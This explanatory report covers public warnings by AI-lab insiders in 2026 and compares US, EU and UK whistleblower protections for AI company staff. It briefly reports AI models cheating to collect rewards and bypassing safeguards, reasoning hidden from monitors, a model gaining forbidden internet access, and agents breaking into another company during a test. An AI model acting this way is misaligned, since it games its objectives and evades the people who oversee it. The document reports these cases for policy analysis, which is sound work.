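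The resignations of May 2024 had a more concrete result. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman models, left in the same week, and Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Daniel Kokotajlo had also left that spring. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes his concerns as similar to Coxon's. Within weeks OpenAI said it was dropping the exit terms that threatened former employees' shares. But reporters had the wording of those terms, so the company had a specific text to defend or delete. Any executive would have found it much harder to settle Coxon's complaint within a month.

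### Whether a communications firm helped

On 24 September Pirate Wires, a publication that covers technology and politics, reported that a communications firm named DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon on media appearances. The firm has represented prominent people in AI safety, including the author Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR*, the evidence came from two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. In a post on X, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, Pirate Wires added that, according to one source, the firm had booked Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of stopping AI development, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

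On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon replied, "Not at all." Coxon told The Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, but had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it.

The answer to the Post is compatible with the email, which concerns an interview after the announcement. The answer to Baier is harder to defend if the firm was already arranging Coxon's interviews that day, because Baier did not limit the question to the period before the post, though Coxon may have understood it that way. The claim about Soares would matter more, since it implies that the firm knew the date in advance, but its only source is one unnamed person. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires' requests for comment.

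Coxon did take some advice. Kokotajlo says that he counselled Coxon before the resignation. This is consistent with Coxon's account that he decided to leave on his own and then consulted friends and people in AI safety.

Some critics go further. Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher, described Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* as a long-time believer in AI doom who joined the industry and then chose his moment, with an organised network behind him. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its funders support AI safety groups. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. The Hindustan Times profile partly supports Goertzel's account, because Coxon had read a famous book on the dangers of superintelligence at school and had lived among people who discussed those dangers. But a former colleague remembered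 him as a "normal researcher". A friend who argued that pretraining could be dangerous had also failed to persuade him to move to safety work, which would be odd if he had joined the industry as an infiltrator.

Many people use publicists to book interviews, and using one doesn't make a warning false. But Coxon had asked the public to trust his account of what insiders say privately, so if he gave an incomplete answer about his own dealings, it was a damaging mistake. He could have said that friends and a firm were helping him with the interviews, and the story would probably have ended within a day.

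### What companies gain from alarming statements

Executives who say their own product might kill everyone raise the question of what they gain by saying so. The Los Angeles Times report focuses on the elections and stock market listings that were approaching at the time. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and using safety to justify barriers that smaller competitors could not overcome. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war.

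Conrad Stosz, who once led the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noticed that the companies were proposing to write their own audit rules and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. Stosz has a stake in the outcome because he now works for Transluce, which does such evaluations, but the arrangement he questioned would bring his employer work.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Critics had made similar accusations before Coxon resigned. In June, the AI critic Gary Marcus said that both labs' talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing".

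Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, so the commercial motive explains his behaviour less well than it explains executives'. But even a sincere warning can help the company it accuses, particularly if the company agrees with it in general terms and is left to choose the remedy. The Associated Press reported that the companies saw the post as an opportunity to highlight their own safety work. Kokotajlo worried that all the talk would "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up.

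### The anonymous warnings of November 2026

In Mills's Axios report of 24 November, more than two dozen anonymous sources said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could release the strongest models safely.

The sources blamed two developments in training. In reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at cheating to collect rewards, and sometimes bypass their safeguards to do it. Advanced models also increasingly reach conclusions without writing out the steps, so monitors have less to read.

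One researcher expected that if companies made models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a forecast, and Mills noted that the internal models had not yet surpassed humans in virtually every field. But the sources said the hidden reasoning and the trouble with containment had already occurred. The distinction matters for judging the report because somebody with access could check the claims about what had already occurred.

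Some sources favoured keeping the most powerful models inside the companies and selling products built with them. Anthropic denied that this would make the models safe, and said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". In its reported reply, OpenAI mentioned only its new safety requirements. Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Marks had said in September that senior people tended to be more concerned, so either the companies differ, things changed in the autumn, or employees mean different things by "concern". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that Axios included no executive's response to the charge that executives might put profit first.

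Two dozen sources make it very unlikely that the story is a hoax or comes from a single disgruntled employee, but they don't establish what most staff think. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and Axios did not say how many had seen the tests themselves. The headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", which is stronger than saying that employees doubt they are safe to release now.

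Some support came from named people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman called his essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. A mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The proof is evidence that the models are powerful, but not that they are hard to contain. The Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model, is better evidence that containment is difficult.

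METR's team at Anthropic may be able to test some of the allegations and publish what it finds. The situation is worse at OpenAI, where Transluce, for example, may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company.

Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in premarket trading on the day of the report. The drop may have had other causes, but alarm about a company's models is not always good for its valuation.

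### Arguments for and against going public

People who favour going public usually argue first that it creates pressure, because a manager can ignore an internal memo. After Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive had to say how far he agreed, and its alignment lead publicly admitted that the company lacked a plan. But Kokotajlo's complaint suggests that this pressure can fade once a company agrees in general terms. A demand that someone can either meet or refuse, such as publishing a particular test result, would be harder to deflect that way.

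A public statement also leaves a record. At the end of 2027, anyone will be able to compare Coxon's forecast with what happened, whereas an official who heard it in a private meeting could deny remembering it. But the record Coxon left is mainly opinion, so it will be more useful for judging him, and perhaps Hubinger and Williams, than for investigating Anthropic.

The third attraction of going public is that it reaches a larger audience, including voters, investors and families of AI staff, who don't attend classified briefings. A politician who hears the same worry from all of them has a reason to act. Attention faded in February without much political effect, though, which suggests some caution.

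But a mass audience tends to receive a simplified version. Coxon distinguished between OpenAI and Anthropic, explained why sensible people kept building something they feared, and was hopeful about coordination, but most headlines kept only the phrase "kill us all". Something similar happened in November, when Neera Tanden, a former Biden adviser, argued that nobody should release technology they can't control. The sources were also worried about internal use, which a ban on releases would not address. Supporters can fairly answer that the careful version was available to anyone who wanted it, and that few people would have looked for it without the blunt one.

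Public warnings can also harden political divisions. Some AI boosters treated Coxon's exit as part of a plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies, and once the president has called a danger a hoax, his officials may find it awkward to take it seriously. But Coxon did not create the division. David Sacks, formerly Trump's top AI adviser, was already accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering in June. Insiders can avoid adding to the division, for instance by being completely open about who is helping them.

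People who resign lose their influence inside the company and can no longer see its next model. Coxon had worked on safety for a week, and his first-hand knowledge began to go out of date the day he left. He probably lost little, since a researcher with four months' service has little say over how fast Anthropic moves. Someone like Hubinger, who spoke out and kept his job, would lose much more by resigning. His case shows that staff can sometimes speak out without leaving, although it helped that his chief executive was about to say much the same thing. Benton left but kept working on the problem by moving to an evaluator.

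Insiders' claims are also hard to verify. Companies hold the logs and test results, so they can dismiss a claim as unproven while withholding the evidence that would settle it. This is a fair complaint about the companies, but it doesn't make the claim true. Without leaking documents, insiders can make their claims easier to assess by saying which statements are observations and which are predictions, whether they saw something themselves, and what result would change their minds. Coxon did part of this when he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. That made for a weaker headline, but it made the rest of what he said easier to trust.

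## What whistleblower law protects

The US whistleblower laws available to AI company staff protect reports to particular managers and officials, not to reporters or the public. They would have given Jacob Coxon almost no protection if he had posted his warning on X and tried to keep his job. European and British law protect some public statements, under strict conditions.

No single US statute covers everyone. Which one applies depends on the employee's job, the state they work in, and whether the company has government contracts or is publicly traded.

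| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Whom they can tell | Main remedy | Press or public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Court orders, legal fees | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, many contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | No |
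| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Much the same as in New York | Supervisors, public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | No |
| Federal contractor statutes | Employees of contractors and subcontractors | Breaches of law and serious misuse tied to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, responsible managers | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | No |
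| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Shareholder fraud, breaches of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, badly handled dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | No |
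| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Employer, national authorities, EU bodies | Compensation under national law | Yes, with conditions |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to anyone's health or safety | Employer, designated regulators, MPs | Compensation from a tribunal | Yes, with stricter conditions |

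### California's SB 53

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The act protects a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A safety researcher or an incident responder would normally qualify. Coxon probably would not have qualified for most of his career, because he worked on pretraining until a week before he quit. Contractors and outside evaluators don't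 qualify because they are not employees of the developer.

A covered employee can report two things. One is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

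- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the risk exists, and doesn't have to wait for the harm or prove that it will happen. The threshold is still very high. Sayidali and colleagues compare it unfavourably with the "substantial and specific" danger standard that has protected federal employees for decades, which courts have not read as requiring a catastrophe. The OpenAI team that noticed forbidden internet access in May 2026 had evidence of a model evading control, but would have struggled to connect it to 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

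Employees can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, which may prove more useful in practice. The act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reports that colleagues skipped a test promised in the framework may therefore be reporting a violation of law. In 2024, before SB 53 was enacted, OpenAI insiders had to argue that such a failure misled investors.

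The act protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The term "federal authority" is broad and probably includes the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. The list does not include METR or journalists. It also does not name California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office runs the system through which companies and the public report critical safety incidents.

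Employees outside the narrow definition can use California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports something to a government agency or a suitable manager with reasonable cause to believe that it violates state or federal law. A pretraining researcher could use it to report a breach of SB 53. The narrow definition therefore matters most when the danger is grave but breaks no law. Under the general statute, but not SB 53, a court presumes retaliation if the employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer rebuts that presumption.

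SB 53 also bans company rules and contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues and can make it pay a successful employee's legal fees.

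Large frontier developers must also have an anonymous internal channel. CalMatters, which reproduces the bill's official digest, says covered employees can use it if they believe in good faith that there is a reportable danger or breach. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee every month and give officers and directors quarterly summaries of the reports and its responses. It must also notify staff of their rights every year and have them acknowledge the notice.

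These duties cover two gaps in OpenAI's published policy, which provides for a 30-day update only in misconduct cases and lets the company decide whether a concern reaches the board. A safety researcher in California may therefore have better rights than the policy suggests. The directors may not act on the report, but they will find it harder to claim they were not told. The company does not have to give the report to any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

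### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, but their general whistleblower statutes matter at least as much to a worried employee.

New York's Labor Law 740 protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer's conduct breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and it covers employees in any role, former employees and many independent contractors. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor. Exceptions include cases where the employee reasonably fears that the supervisor would destroy evidence or that the danger is imminent and serious.

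Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only state that protects more than reports of legal violations. That seems out of date, because Illinois amended its Whistleblower Act, effective 2025, to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety. An engineer in Chicago or Manhattan may therefore be better protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law than an engineer in San Francisco, where most frontier developers are headquartered.

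Other states may follow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew in 2026 that would protect staff who disclose problems at AI companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Staff of federal contractors

A company that sells AI to the US government is a federal contractor, so its employees have whistleblower rights they may not know about. Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code covers employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors. Section 4712 of title 41 covers most other federal contracts and grants. Both extend to subcontractors' employees.

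These employees can report violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste or abuse of authority connected with a contract or grant. They can also report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The phrase about danger doesn't mention the contract in either statute, so an employee could argue that it covers a model the government never bought. The employer would probably reply that Congress meant to protect federal programmes, not to regulate everything a contractor does.

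The list of permitted recipients is long:

- members and committees of Congress;
- inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress;
- the federal employees who oversee or manage the contract;
- the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies;
- courts and grand juries;
- a manager or other employee at the company whose job includes investigating or correcting misconduct.

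The list does not include a White House adviser with no role in the contract, and a senior Pentagon official does not qualify by rank alone. An engineer who wants to warn such a person would be safer sending the same information to the department's inspector general first.

The employee has three years to file a retaliation complaint with the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order reinstatement, back pay and other compensation. If the agency denies relief, or does nothing for 210 days after the complaint, the employee can sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The employee cannot sign these rights away in an employment contract.

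The protection depends on whether the employer works under a government contract or subcontract. Google staff have a good claim to it because of the company's Pentagon deal. Anthropic staff may have a weaker claim under the defence statute because the Pentagon blacklisted the company, although a surviving subcontract or a civilian contract could still bring them under one of the two laws.

### Intelligence work and classified information

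Neither contractor statute covers a disclosure about an intelligence agency's activities, or about something the employee discovered while working on a contract for such an agency. Section 3234 of title 50 applies instead. It protects contractor employees who report violations of law, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or substantial and specific dangers. The report must go to someone on a short list of recipients, mainly the head of the agency, the director of national intelligence, the relevant inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees.

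An employee with an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse involving an intelligence activity, can take it to the intelligence community's inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and pass it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven more days to send it to the intelligence committees. These deadlines are much shorter than those for contractors, but the statute leaves it to the president to enforce the ban on retaliation. An employee can't simply sue under it, as a contractor's employee can after 210 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is also a permitted recipient, but he leads the president's Super Intelligence Force, so someone with a complaint about the administration's own use of AI may prefer an inspector general.

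A separate provision bars agencies from revoking a security clearance in retaliation for a protected report. This matters a great deal to people who need a clearance to do their jobs.

None of these laws allows an employee to give classified information to a reporter, however serious the danger. The recipient must also have a clearance and a need to know the information. An insider who isn't sure whether something is classified should ask the inspector general's office how to submit it before putting any of it in an email.

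### Trade-secret immunity

Section 1833(b) of title 18 protects whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law. They must either disclose the secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or include it in a court filing made under seal. Employees, contractors and consultants all qualify.

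This immunity covers trade-secret claims but does not prohibit dismissal. It also does not mention claims for breach of contract, so an employer might sue over a confidentiality agreement instead. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against people who report crimes to the authorities, but fighting the case could be expensive for an insider. For the employees it covers, SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures.

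The immunity also does not excuse someone who broke into a system to get the document, and an employee may have to defend a lawsuit before the immunity defeats it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's employee had taken documents from the office and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's lawsuit at an early stage because the court did not yet know what was in the documents or how he meant to use them.

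California's law has probably made the immunity more valuable, because a company's failure to follow its published safety framework can now be a suspected violation of state law as well as a broken promise. An employee who confidentially gives the state attorney general a secret test result showing such a failure has a good argument for immunity.

Employers have to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with their staff. An employer that leaves it out can still sue, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the federal trade-secret statute from an employee who never received the notice.

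### Companies that list their shares

Anthropic's sale of shares in the autumn of 2026 gave its employees another protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud or breaches of securities rules. An employee who knows that a safety claim in Anthropic's investor documents is false could report it to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

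Some court decisions under this law show how the AI bills might work. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper. The court found that Congress had listed who could receive protected disclosures and had not included the media.

Employees have done better on the burden of proof. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a whistleblower does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer can still win by showing that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply the same burden of proof to claims by AI staff.

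The question of who is covered has caused more trouble. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries. Four years later, in *Lawson v. FMR*, the Supreme Court confirmed that the law also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. An unclear definition can evidently leave people unprotected for years before Congress or the courts correct it.

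### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors; its House counterpart is H.R. 3460. The bill would apply to almost any employer, not only frontier developers, and would cover current and former employees and independent contractors.

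The bill covers reports of two kinds. An "AI security vulnerability" is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about Chinese infiltration of OpenAI seems close to what the drafters had in mind. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

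The National Whistleblower Center considers the part about dangers particularly significant, since it answers the complaint in the Right to Warn letter. Luskin emphasises in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that staff acting in good faith would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The bill's test is reasonable belief, which is slightly stricter than good faith. A sincere employee who ignored obvious contrary evidence might fail it.

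Under the bill, staff could take a concern to a regulatory official or agency, the attorney general, law enforcement, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with it. The FBI clearly qualifies as law enforcement. White House staff and most Pentagon officials are not obviously regulators, so it is unclear whether the bill would protect an insider who consulted them. SB 53 is broader here because it covers disclosures to a "federal authority".

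An employee who suffers retaliation would go through these steps:

1. The employee files a complaint with the secretary of labor, under the procedure that already applies to airline whistleblowers.
2. The employee shows that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, and the employer tries to prove that it would have done the same anyway.
3. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.
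4. A successful employee gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

The time limits are easy to misread. The six-year limit that the Legal 500 describes applies to the lawsuit in step three. The airline procedure gives people 90 days to file the complaint in step one, and the bill doesn't replace that limit. An employee who waited a year could still be in time for the lawsuit but too late to file the complaint that must come before it. The wording on lawsuits is also unclear. It bars an action more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the employee learned the key facts, without saying which limit prevails. Congress could settle this with a two-word change. Gitau and colleagues assume that the later limit prevails, and the bill's ten-year maximum would make little sense otherwise.

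No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into private arbitration first. The bill offers no reward like those the Securities and Exchange Commission pays to whistleblowers.

### Gaps in the bill

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want it to be stronger. Their main objection is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". The law for federal workers protects the disclosure of a danger regardless of how the agency responded. Under this bill, an employee might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could cite almost any measure it had taken, such as a meeting or a new monitor, as an appropriate response.

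The reasonable-belief standard would reduce this problem, since an employee could be wrong about the response and still be protected. But the phrase has no settled meaning, and an employee deciding whether to speak needs to know what it means before a court has ruled. OpenAI's on-call staff responded to the June 2026 alert by examining it and letting the test continue. A lawsuit could depend on whether such a response was appropriate.

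The bill also leaves a gap for outside evaluators, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. A METR researcher who tests a model at Anthropic works for METR, so the bill would not treat Anthropic as the researcher's employer. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That would help, but a developer would most likely punish an evaluator by not inviting the organisation back, and the reason would be hard to prove.

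How the law treats shares could matter more to many staff than any of this. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which median total pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half is equity and a court decides that "back pay" means salary alone, double back pay for one year would be about $557,000. That only matches what the engineer would have earned anyway, and it leaves out any rise in the share price. The law on unvested equity is unsettled, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that stock options are not wages. Lost shares might still count as compensatory damages, but the bill could remove the doubt by naming them.

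Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to:

- protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law, which is where most of the new rules are;
- ban agreements that discourage staff from reporting, as the securities rule used against OpenAI's old contracts does, because many people obey a clause that no court would enforce;
- presume retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days;
- let a court keep people in their jobs while the case continues;
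- protect employees on work visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country along with the job;
- protect people who help a colleague report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be unlawful;
- fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime.

The last proposal, criminal liability, is the hardest to justify. It might make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever complained, even those who deserved dismissal, and it could lose the bill votes. The visa proposal looks more urgent, because back pay two years later is of little use to someone who had to leave the country within months.

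The bill could also leave employees unprotected when they disclose trade secrets. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, while the trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law. If an employee tells a regulator about a danger that breaks no law, and includes a trade secret to explain it, the employer might argue that the disclosure was not lawful. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to everything the bill lets employees report.

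Finally, the bill would not protect public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting it when other channels have failed or are plainly futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They call this unprecedented in the United States. That is true for private employers under the laws in the table, but not for the federal government. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on long-distance flights. The law for government workers protects such disclosures unless a statute specifically forbids them or the information is classified. Congress could adapt that rule for AI companies, but it would have to decide how to treat trade secrets, which the government does not have in the same way.

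### Where the bill stands

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to The Legal 500. A single senator can block a bill under this procedure, and Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The version that Grassley and Chris Coons proposed for the annual defence bill was the best chance of passing the protections sooner. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the push that month to add AI provisions to the bill centred on chip exports to China.

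The next Congress may be more receptive to the bill, which already has support from both parties. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Donald Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. He might find a ban on retaliation easier to accept because it regulates employers rather than models, but he has made no public commitment.

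### Whether a federal law could override the states

Congress can replace state law with its own, which lawyers call preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build models, and it included its own whistleblower protections.

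Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July to address severe risks. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect laws of general application.

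Whistleblower protection is not one of the three subjects, and the general employment statutes in California, New York and Illinois look safe. SB 53's employee provisions are less certain because they apply only to frontier developers, not to employers generally. They could also lose much of their use without being repealed. If Congress overrode California's duty to follow a published safety framework, employees could no longer report a breach of the framework as a violation of SB 53, and only the catastrophic-risk category would remain. If Congress replaced that duty with federal ones, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help because it covers breaches of federal law, but Congress would have to pass both the Act and the new duties.

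The risk has fallen since the election. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan published an outline on 19 November under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not endorsed the changes.

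Reuters reported that senators were separately discussing a bill to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, but did not specify which laws. The Trump administration has also attacked state AI laws by executive order, including through a Justice Department task force set up to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though the threat of a lawsuit can make legislators cautious. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May before any court had ruled on the challenges to it. Keith reported that, as of 2 December, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

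### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people than any of the American laws. It protects current, former and prospective workers, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and the staff of suppliers. It also protects the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation. Each member state has put the directive into its own law, so courts, procedures and compensation differ between countries such as France and Ireland.

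The directive protects people who report breaches of particular EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 these laws have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The person reporting must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned such a breach, so a general fear that AI will kill everyone would not be enough.

The AI Act nevertheless makes it easier to report a serious danger as a breach of the law. It requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. An engineer who thinks the company is ignoring a severe risk can argue that it has breached one of these duties, whereas in the United States the same engineer might have nothing unlawful to report.

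It is harder to say whether the law covers unreleased models. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company's duties on systemic risk can apply during development if it plans to release the model in Europe, but the Act may not cover a model that a company builds only for its own use in California. That would leave out some of the systems that worried employees most in 2026.

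Staff can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. For general-purpose models, the public authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People connected with a model provider through their work can use it in any official EU language, remain anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

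Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, who helped assess the American bill, advised the AI Office on the tool. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI. It accepts information about American companies that offer models in Europe, but European law doesn't necessarily protect every employee who uses it. An engineer in San Francisco with a California contract would probably have to fight a dismissal under American law. That engineer should check whether American law protects reports to foreign authorities, which SB 53 does not include in its list of recipients.

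European law can protect a statement to the press or on social media in three situations:

- The person reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- The person reasonably believes the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
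- The person reasonably believes that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to one would lead to retaliation, because of circumstances such as the concealment of evidence.

The second could plausibly apply to an employee in Paris who learned that agents were breaking into another company and that managers had decided to let the test continue. The employee would still have to limit the disclosure to what was necessary to reveal the breach.

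Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that it had another good reason for its action. This is better for the employee than the American tests, which first require some evidence that the report contributed to the harm. Contracts cannot waive the protection, and a person who meets the directive's conditions is not liable for revealing a trade secret. The directive does not override national rules on classified information or legal privilege.

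### Britain

Britain left the EU before the directive took effect there, so Google DeepMind's London staff depend on the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The act has no special rules for AI. It protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, damage to the environment, or a danger to the health or safety of any individual. The danger doesn't have to be illegal or threaten more than one person.

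The safest people to tell are the employer, a lawyer, or a regulator that the government has designated for the subject. Members of Parliament can also receive disclosures on those subjects. The AI Security Institute has the technical expertise to understand a warning, but that does not make it a designated recipient, so an employee should check the current list before reporting to it.

A worker can go to the press if the disclosure is reasonable in the circumstances, not for personal gain, and about something the worker believes to be substantially true. Normally the worker must also have already raised the problem with the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. These last requirements do not apply if the problem is exceptionally serious. An employment tribunal would decide afterwards whether the problem was that serious, and could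 award unlimited compensation. A confidentiality agreement cannot prevent a protected disclosure, but a worker risks losing the protection by giving a newspaper a model's design when a description of the danger would have been enough.

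## What earlier insiders achieved

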